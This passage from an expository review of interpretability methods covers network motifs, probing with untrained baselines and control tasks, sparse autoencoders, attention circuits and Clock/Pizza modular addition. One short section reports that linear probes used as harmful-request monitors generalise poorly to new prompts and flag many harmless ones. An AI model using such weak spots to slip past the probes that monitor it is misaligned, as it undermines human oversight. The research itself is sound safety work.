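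Zahn and colleagues say in their abstract that the results suggest how motif distributions could encode a network's function, but in the paper they call linking the two "beyond the scope of this work". Their experiment can't establish that link, because all 350 networks had the same task, architecture and pruning method, and any of these could have produced the shared profile. Applying the same pruning method to networks trained on a different task would show whether the task matters. Zahn and colleagues suggest comparing the networks with randomly pruned ones, which would test the effect of the pruning method.

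They draw one conclusion about function, that the network needs some minimum number of chains to do its job. They infer this from the Z-score for chains, which stopped falling at high levels of pruning. But any network with hidden layers has this requirement, because an input can reach the output only along a chain.

### What the random networks keep fixed

In the invented example, the random networks had the same number of connections as the real one but spread them differently over the four units. A stricter comparison would also keep each unit's number of inputs. Every random network would then have one unit with six inputs and exactly 15 pairs, so the pattern would no longer count as a motif. The Z-score of 4.9 showed only that one unit had kept most of the connections.

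The same problem affects the flight-control networks. If a unit $u$ has $a_u$ inputs and $b_u$ outputs, then

$$\text{pairs of inputs} = \sum_u \frac{a_u(a_u-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{three-unit chains} = \sum_u a_u b_u$$

The second formula holds because each input to a unit forms a chain with each of its outputs. Similar formulas give the number of input triples, output pairs and output triples. So the counts of five of the eight patterns depend only on how many inputs and outputs each unit has. The random networks did not preserve the number of inputs and outputs per unit, so the five Z-scores measure how unevenly pruning distributed the connections. For instance, three-unit chains will be rarer than chance if units that keep many inputs tend to keep few outputs. This is a fact about single units and doesn't require any larger building block. Only four-unit chains, bi-fans and diamonds could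 still be motifs under the stricter comparison.

Biologists usually make the stricter comparison. As Ingram and colleagues explain, the original method rewires the real network at random while keeping each node's number of connections. Later researchers argued that this can still miss an important factor, distance, because molecules in different parts of a cell are less likely to interact. They built random networks that took distance into account, and this change alone made the bi-fan the most prevalent motif in the gene networks of both *E. coli* and yeast.

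### Patterns that a layered design rules out

For an artificial network, the counterpart of distance is the layer a unit belongs to. Three nodes can be connected in 13 ways if no node connects to itself. When connections run only from one layer to the next, just three of these are possible: a chain, two units that feed a third, and one unit that feeds two others. Training cannot produce the other ten. If the random networks lacked this layer structure, they would contain cycles that the real network cannot have. Patterns that fit the layers would then look unusually common, and the absence of cycles would look like a discovery. Zahn and colleagues avoided this mistake by giving their random networks the same layers as the real one.

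Ahnert and Fink's reply doesn't help much with feedforward neural networks. A lack of cycles in a cell needs explaining, because cells could have them. Feedforward networks have no cycles by design, so anyone who knows the architecture already knows, without counting motifs, that the network will settle.

The feedforward loop is also among the ten impossible patterns, because X would have to be both one layer and two layers before Z. Residual connections make it possible by letting a layer's output reach all later layers directly. The induction circuit, for example, is wired as a feedforward loop, because its first-layer head affects the output through the second-layer head and can also affect it directly through the residual stream. However, Singh and colleagues removed the direct route and found that it contributes almost nothing.

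The biological account of the feedforward loop would not carry over to a transformer. It relies on the intermediate node, Y, taking time to build up while the signal lasts, but a transformer computes each layer once per token, so no signal within that pass can be brief or lasting. A recurrent network receives its input over time, so a feedforward loop could in principle work as a filter there, given suitable weights.

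### Rotated copies of one circuit

Circuit motifs avoid some of these problems because researchers identify them after working out what the units respond to. Equivariance is the example that Olah's group has described in most detail. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), they examine ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 that respond to the same shape at ten orientations. They apply the standard mathematical definition:

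$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of ten responses at one point in image $x$. On the left of the equation, $g$ rotates the image around that point, and on the right it moves each response to the detector for the new orientation. If the detectors are evenly spaced, they are 36 degrees apart. So if one of them responds with 0.9 and the image turns by 36 degrees, its neighbour should respond with about 0.9. Researchers can check this by rotating images that activate one detector and recording how the others respond.

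The weights show the same symmetry. Each later curve detector receives excitation from earlier detectors for the same orientation and inhibition from those for the opposite one. What matters is the relation between two detectors, which stays the same when both rotate:

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

where $T$ turns a detector into its rotated copy. Someone who understands how one curve detector works therefore understands approximately how all ten work. Olah and colleagues compare this to noticing that a long computer program contains the same function many times over.

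The symmetry also extends to hue and reflection. Some units detect the same feature in different hues. Each is excited by units for its own hue in the previous layer and inhibited by units for slightly different hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common. The pattern also occurs in reverse, when detectors for a colour contrast at many angles combine into one unit that responds to a coloured centre whatever the angle. The weights again rotate with the input.

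A pattern like this can come from training or from design. Convolution builds in the copies of a detector at different positions, but InceptionV1 has to learn the rotated copies. Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design. It developed counterparts of several feature families from the original, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur. This was a good test of their groupings, which could have been wrong. However, the model's accuracy was very poor because they hadn't tried to tune it, so the result doesn't show that built-in rotation improves a classifier.

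The objection about wiring and function is weak here, because a circuit motif includes the weights and what the units detect. But unlike network-motif analysis, the work on circuit motifs doesn't compare its findings with chance. Researchers found these families by looking through neurons, and chose some of the published examples for their clean weights. The copies are approximate, and some families are missing rotated detectors. One could measure how closely the weights between all the detectors in a layer follow the symmetry, and compare the result with that of an untrained network.

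The symmetry also does not explain by itself why training produced it. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so all ten detectors are useful, and convolutional layers can learn a filter at any angle. Training the same architecture on images whose curves face only a few directions would help separate the influence of the data from that of the architecture. If the network developed no detectors for the missing directions, the full set would depend on the data.

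It is unclear how far any of this extends to language models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that families of features will make very large models manageable, and quotes his group's earlier view that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits. He gives little evidence from language models. Some neurons seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language, which would make them a family with two variables, token and language. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Superposition makes families hard to find and counts of motifs among neurons less reliable. If a neuron helps represent five unrelated features, an arrow between it and another neuron may combine several unrelated connections.

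## What probing adds to architecture, and what it takes from it

Researchers usually find out what information a network's units carry by training a probe on the network's activations, since counting connections doesn't show this. Probing can reveal differences between two trained networks with the same architecture. But architecture also affects how well a probe does, and a probe trained on a network with random weights can score surprisingly high.

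### How a probe works

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied whether ELMo, an early language model that reads text in both directions, represents parts of speech. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a property and find labelled examples. They used the Penn Treebank, in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as "noun, plural".
2. Run the network on the sentences and save each word's vector at one layer. The network's weights stay fixed.
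3. Train a classifier to predict the tag from the vector. Their linear probe computes $\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$ from the vector $h$, and training sets only $A$ and $b$.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that it didn't see in training.

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe gave the right part-of-speech tag for 97.2 per cent of words. This shows that the layer's vectors contain information about parts of speech, but not that ELMo uses this information to predict words.

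The small "exclusive or" network makes the difference easy to see. Its hidden unit $h_1$ gives the number of inputs that are on, and $h_2$ is 1 only if both are. A probe can tell whether at least one input is on by computing $h_1 - h_2$, which is right in all four cases. Now compare two networks with these same hidden units:

- One has the output $y = h_2$, so it computes "and". Setting $h_1$ to zero removes the information that the probe found, but every answer stays the same.
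- The other has the output $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, so it computes "exclusive or". Setting $h_1$ to zero makes it answer "no" to everything.

Any probe of the hidden units gives the same result for both networks, although only one of them needs $h_1$.

### Removing what the probe found

In a larger network, a property rarely has a unit to itself. If a linear probe detects a yes-or-no property with the weights $w$, researchers can remove the part of each vector that lies along $w$:

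$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Since $w \cdot h'$ is zero, that probe can no longer tell the cases apart. The researchers then run the remaining layers on $h'$ and check whether the output changes more than it does when they remove a random direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss such follow-ups under the names amnesic probing and causal probing in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

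Either result can mislead. If the behaviour stays the same, the network may have used a second copy of the information along another direction. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe on the altered vectors. If the behaviour changes, the removal may have damaged something else. In the "and" network, the probe's direction is $(1, -1)$. Removing it when one input is on changes the hidden units from $(1, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The output rises from 0 to ½, the highest value that does not count as "yes", even though this network did not need information about whether at least one input was on.

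### What the causal mask hides from a probe

Because a causal mask hides later tokens, "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was closed" produce exactly the same vector at "bank". If 80 per cent of texts that begin "The bank" are about finance, no probe at that word can identify the meaning more than 80 per cent of the time, however good the model is. ELMo also reads the words that follow, so a probe on it could score higher. That would reflect the difference in design and wouldn't show that ELMo understands "bank" better.

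A trained network may fall well short of the limit that the mask sets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to predict the tokens that three language models would generate several positions later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes were no better, within the margin of error, than a baseline using only token frequency, in every layer of all three models.

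The mask alone can't explain the probe's poor accuracy. If a model always generates its most probable next token, the text so far determines everything it will generate, so a perfect probe is possible even with the mask. The poor accuracy is therefore evidence about what these models had learned to represent, at least in a form that a linear probe can decode.

### What a network contains before training

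An untrained transformer already favours the first and last positions and preserves much of its input. An untrained baseline repeats the probe's measurement on a network with the same architecture but random weights, to show how much of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on training the network.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Its 35 yes-or-no tasks include deciding whether a biography describes a nurse, whether a review is positive, and whether a document is in a particular language. The probes read activations averaged over all tokens in a text. They were 94 per cent accurate with the trained network and 84 per cent with the random one.

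Training therefore added 10 percentage points and cut the error rate from 16 to 6 per cent, a reduction of more than 60 per cent. Training's share of the probe's success depends on how well guessing would score. A 2026 study of the same tasks gives the guessing rate as 50 per cent. At that rate, the random network provided 34 of the 44 points above guessing and training provided the other 10, less than a quarter. But Karvonen and colleagues require only that positive examples make up at least a fifth of each dataset. If they made up exactly a fifth, always answering "no" would score 80 per cent, and training would account for 10 of the 14 points above that.

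Probes do so well on networks with random weights because the architecture preserves information about the input. A random embedding table still gives every token its own vector, and residual connections carry that vector through the layers. High-dimensional random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so an average over the text keeps a rough record of which tokens occurred. A linear probe can learn to detect French from the directions of words such as "le" and "des". Because this evidence comes from the text, a classifier that sees only a list of the words might do equally well, and a careful study would include that comparison too.

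Linear probes succeed more easily on wide networks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) builds on a classical result that a linear function can recover almost any smooth property of the input from enough random features. In the paper's simulation, once a random network had about 100 units, a probe could almost perfectly recover the two numbers used to generate each input.

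They also probed DINOv3, an image model, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. Probes on the trained model explained 88 per cent of the variation in position, compared with 33 per cent for a copy with random weights. However, all the probes used the same fixed penalty on large probe weights, which put the random copy at a disadvantage because its activations varied less. Tuning the penalty raised the random copy's score to 66 per cent. A researcher who doesn't tune the baseline's probe could easily overestimate the effect of training, much as an untuned learning rate can make a convolution look essential to recall.

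Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the prediction in reverse, from the property to the activations. If a property is one of the main things a network represents, it should account for much of the variation in the network's activations. Positions accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in the trained DINOv3 and 2 per cent in the random copy, a much larger ratio than in ordinary probing. This measure isn't a reliable sign of training either. On two other collections of images, the trained model was easier to probe than the random one but scored lower on the reverse measure, partly because the random model's activations varied in only a few directions.

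### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also do well because it learned the task during its own training. Hewitt and Liang's probes were trained on tens of thousands of sentences, and a probe can memorise each word's usual tag if the vector identifies the word.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence. If "dog" gets the tag for a past-tense verb, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can learn them only by memorising the words one by one. They call this a control task, and define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

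| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but much better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the MLP to ten hidden units barely reduced that accuracy, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for the real task.

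Selectivity also changes the comparison with an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors but put layers with random weights above them:

| Vectors given to a linear probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

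Probes predict parts of speech from ELMo's second layer hardly more accurately than from random layers. But Hewitt and Liang point out that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that still gets the tags right must rely more on something else, presumably what ELMo learned about words in context. The similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that training taught the layer nothing about parts of speech.

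This is plausible, but selectivity can also rise just because a layer has lost information about the current word's identity. The second layer's selectivity is 10.8 points higher than that of the random layers, and 10.5 of those points come from worse performance on random tags.

Other researchers object to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but always has the same tag in a control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag, so the control is an unnatural comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its method prompts the language model for the tag instead of training a separate classifier on the model's activations, and it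 scored 74 per cent on a control task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had shown the opposite.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly one can describe the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that memorises thousands of words produces a long description even if it is accurate. According to the paper, this measure avoids the need to tune the probe's size to make it selective.

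Researchers still use control tasks but adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether activation patching with a vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among vectors at the same position, so that only position helps a probe predict them.

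All 50 real probes beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes must have used information besides position.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

With a probe, the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for features without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. It is a small network that turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

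$$z = \max(0,\ W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active entries:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers hope that each latent will represent a single feature, even where the network's neurons each help represent several. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often have a language model describe what activates each one. They then measure how well a language model can use the description to predict where the latent is active, and call the result an automated interpretability score.

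*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups of SAEs received similar automated interpretability scores. For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that the scores could be used to tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

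In another version, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so "cat" had a different vector each time. The scores then fell almost to chance. A high score therefore seems to depend heavily on each token having a consistent vector, which the embedding table provides before any training.

A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so it gets an excellent interpretability score even if the network has computed nothing interesting. To look for such latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in random networks. The interpretability scores did not reflect this difference.

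Karvonen and colleagues found measures that do separate the two. They trained SAEs on the same Pythia-1B networks as in their probing comparison:

| Measure | What it tests | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts when a latent is active | Trained, slightly |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a concept | Trained, clearly |
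| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents removes an unwanted concept | Trained, clearly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a concept's latents harms only the probe for that concept | Random |

Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the probe learns to use gender as well as profession. It then deletes the latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on a balanced set. If profession is still easy to read but gender isn't, the probe's accuracy improves. This is a causal test of the probe, but it doesn't show whether the language model uses gender.

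Targeted probe perturbation scores for trained and random networks aren't comparable, because the metric measures changes in a probe's accuracy and probes on the random network start from a lower accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues warn against taking random networks' apparent advantage on this metric at face value.

Even the measures on which trained networks do better don't show that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. In others, either the directions or the weights that determine when each latent is active were fixed at random values.

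The best restricted SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing tests whether, for example, changing a few latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language of Paris.

The directions that had to stay "close" to random could still move by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for substantial learning. With completely fixed directions, causal editing fell to about 0.6 and reconstruction was clearly worse, so learned directions matter for those measures. In sparse probing, however, SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

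Sparse probing can distinguish a trained language model from a random one, but not a trained SAE from one with random directions. This is probably because a single latent can identify a concept only if the concept is easy to read from the activations, which depends on the language model's training. If the concept is easy to read, many different sets of directions can detect it. The score is therefore good evidence about the model but poor evidence that the SAE has found the features the model uses.

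Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

### Do probes work on new kinds of input?

Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued what they could read from activations. More recent work also uses probes as monitors, for example to detect harmful requests. A monitor has to work on inputs unlike its training data, and ordinary held-out tests don't check whether it does.

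*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them to two later versions of each, a reasoning model and a chat model. The probes ranked requests about as well on the later versions as on the base models, although further training had turned the direction associated with harm by up to 35 degrees. This makes sense geometrically, because a probe still picks up about 82 per cent of a signal that has turned by 35 degrees.

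New prompts were a bigger problem for the probes than new models. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a baseline that used only the prompts' words, but much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set. There, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The score at which a probe should flag a prompt also differed between datasets, so a developer would have to set it again for each use.

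Other recent papers report similar problems. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to rate language learners' writing. Agreement with human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 on new texts from the collections used in training but 0.379 on texts from other collections. The probes' advantage over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, and the paper suggests that they had learned to recognise languages and topics instead of proficiency. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations, which are also difficult for language models.

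Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3 probes on scenes drawn in a different style. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. The gain from training was about the same in both styles, so the model had learned something about position that didn't depend on how the scene was drawn. A drop in accuracy on new kinds of input therefore doesn't show by itself that a probe relied only on shortcuts, and including an untrained baseline makes the test more informative.

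### Probing compared with explanation from architecture

| | Probing | Explanation from architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can one read from this network's activations? | What difference does this design make, compared with another? |
| Evidence | Accuracy on new data, with an untrained baseline and a control task; an intervention to show use | A proof, or retraining with one motif changed; checks on the trained network |
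| Models covered | The network and layer tested, on similar inputs | All networks that meet a proof's assumptions, or networks like those retrained |
| Typical error | Assuming that the network learned or uses whatever a probe can read | Assuming that whatever helps training also produces the behaviour |

Probing adds details about the trained network that its architecture doesn't determine. But interpreting a probe's accuracy often requires knowing the architecture, because the same accuracy can mean different things in different architectures.

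Recall from context is a good example. In the standard account of induction, when a transformer reads "A 2 C 3", the first attention layer adds "preceded by C" to the vector at 3. Suppose a probe on that layer's output in a trained network can identify the preceding letter. In a transformer with random weights, attention is spread almost evenly over all earlier tokens, so a probe at 3 should detect traces of both A and C but do poorly at identifying which came last. If probing works much better on the trained network than on the random one, the trained network has probably learned the first step of induction.

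In Mamba, the short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, even when its weights are random. A probe on the convolution's output could probably identify the preceding token before any training, so researchers would learn little about what Mamba had learned from a probe that succeeds after training. They would still need to remove or patch the information to find out whether later steps use it.

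## What circuit analysis adds to architecture, and what it takes from it

Researchers use circuit analysis to find which information a network uses, because probing alone can't show this. The analysis starts from the architecture, which determines what components exist and which can affect which others. But training may spread one function over many components, so the components named in the design are often the wrong units for explaining the trained network.

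### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. Elhage and colleagues point out that these matrices affect the result only in pairs. If we leave out the scaling factor, the score of position $j$ for position $i$, and the vector that the head adds at position $i$, are

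$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top}(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_OW_V)\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention. The first product, the QK circuit, determines where the head looks. The second, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. This is only algebra, so it holds for every attention head whatever its weights are.

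In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, researchers can also multiply these products by the embedding and unembedding matrices. For each head, this gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table contains the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The other shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. From these tables, Elhage and colleagues read off patterns they call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token.

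The way the tokeniser splits words explains some of the odder patterns. "Ralph" with a space before it may be a single token, but without the space, as at the start of a paragraph, it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the earlier " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". This general kind of copying was very common. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly raised the scores of the tokens they attended to.

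### Why a model might write "keep in bay"

The split also predicts a particular kind of mistake. Suppose one head helps a model to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" and at "at", the head has to attend to "keep". Its OV circuit then has to raise the scores of "mind" and "bay", but what it copies from "keep" is the same in both cases. For example, let the head give "keep" 0.6 of its attention at "in" and 0.5 at "at", and let full attention to "keep" add 3 to the score of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay":

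| | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| "keep … at" | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The head boosts "keep in bay" more than "keep at bay". Other numbers would change the sizes of the boosts, but the head still could not boost "keep at bay" without also boosting "keep in bay". Softmax shares are always positive, so if attending to "keep" raises the score of "bay" at one position, it does so at every position.

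An engineer could have worked out from the design that one head cannot store a separate entry for every combination of three tokens, but finding which phrases get mixed up requires examining the trained weights. The constraint also applies to each head rather than the whole model. A second head could handle one of the phrases alone, the direct path from embedding to unembedding could lower the score of "bay" after every "in", or an MLP after the attention layer could respond to the combination itself.

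Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models, although they describe their published examples as slightly cherry-picked. They did not measure how much the errors harm performance or whether larger models make them too.

Reading the two tables entry by entry can also mislead, because tokens compete for attention. Suppose a head scores "not" far above "good". In a review containing only "good" of the two, the head copies from "good". If "not" also appears, it takes nearly all the attention, and the effect of "good" almost disappears. Neither entry for "good" has changed, so one has to consider all the scores in the text together.

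The result is an odd sort of understanding, even for this very simple kind of transformer. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a giant linear regression, where nobody could keep all the numbers in mind even though the algorithm is well understood.

### When the designed parts are the wrong parts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components. Single attention heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated features. Whole layers are too coarse a unit, and some representations seem to span several layers.

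This doesn't conflict with the algebra of attention heads. Every head has a QK and an OV circuit, but nothing guarantees that either has only one function. An engine part usually has its own function because somebody designed it that way, but nobody designed an attention head to complete phrases with "keep".

Researchers therefore often use learned features as the parts of an explanation. A transcoder finds such features much as a sparse autoencoder does. But it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP in the simplified copy of the network on which researchers compute an attribution graph.

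In an invented example, a model reads "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is the" and predicts "yen". The graph might have an edge from the token "Tokyo" to a feature for Japan, and edges from that feature and a feature for currencies to the output "yen". Researchers could test the graph by suppressing the Japan feature in the original model and activating one for Mexico. If the graph is right, the prediction should change to "peso".

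To calculate the edges, researchers usually hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. Elhage and colleagues had used the same method to study attention-only models, because with fixed patterns the output is a linear function of the input tokens. With the patterns fixed in the copy with transcoders, one feature's direct contribution to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 give a contribution of 1.2.

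The graph shows what attention heads copy, but not how they select which tokens to copy from. For example, it can trace information about Japan from "Tokyo" to the end of the sentence, but it doesn't explain why a head attended to "Tokyo". A graph also covers only one prompt, so it takes many graphs to support a claim about a general ability. The Anthropic researchers who introduced the method in 2025 said that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

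The features may also miss much of what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. The altered model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Researchers can add "error nodes" to their circuits to hold whatever the features fail to reconstruct, but these nodes have no interpretation, so if an output depends mostly on them, the labelled features explain little of it.

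The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. A missing feature therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest that designers could make networks easier to take apart, for example by using MLPs in which only a few units are active at a time. Many such attempts have made models perform worse, and in some networks single units still mixed several features. If such a design succeeded, the architectural parts would be good units for circuit analysis because designers had chosen them for that purpose.

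### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic let researchers compare a network's design with the mechanism it learns much more completely. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so on a twelve-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two main algorithms.

Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. On a clock face each hour takes up 30 degrees, so if we measure angles from 0, the number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their coordinates are $(0.5, -0.87)$ and $(0, 1)$.

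The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles. It does so without handling angles directly, by using two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

For 10 and 3, these give the point $(0.87, 0.5)$, which is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The important operation is multiplication, since each term is a coordinate of one number times a coordinate of the other.

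The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of 10 and 3 is $(0.25, 0.07)$, which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their average is $(-0.93, -0.25)$, at 195 degrees. These two averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. The averages of all other pairs that add up to 1 are on this line too, so the network has to identify the line whichever side the average is on. It can do this with an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute because $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$.

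Both algorithms give the correct answer the highest score, but the scores differ. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, they are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is the distance of the average from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the average is the centre itself and the algorithm can't tell their sums apart.

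With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles. In each of the three single-circle versions, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

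### How attention shifts the choice

The Pizza network had an unusual architecture, in which every position received the same fixed attention. An otherwise similar network with ordinary attention learned the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks in between, using an "attention rate" $\alpha$ to mix the two designs:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

Here $M$ is the ordinary attention pattern and $J$ is a matrix of ones. Networks with circular embeddings mostly learned Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones. The change was fairly sharp and occurred at a higher rate in wider networks.

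The first of these results makes sense given what attention computes. Ordinary attention multiplies a value by a share that depends on the input. With fixed shares, the network can only add the two numbers' vectors before they reach the MLP. The MLP can approximate the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs, so that algorithm is still possible, but fixed attention makes the Pizza algorithm easier to learn. Zhong and colleagues explain the effect of width similarly. Widening the network gives its linear layers more capacity, while each attention share remains a single number. They did not test this explanation separately.

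Someone who knew only the architecture could have predicted that fixed attention would discourage multiplication. They could hardly have predicted that the network would represent numbers as points on circles, or that it would compute most sums by finding a line through the centre. They also could not have identified the sums that fail when only one circle is left. But analysing one trained network would not have revealed that the method a network learns depends on the attention rate. Zhong and colleagues had to change the design and train again to discover this.

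Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for circular embeddings, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the networks with two to four layers did. The others also added correctly, but their embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how these networks did it.

### One algorithm or two?

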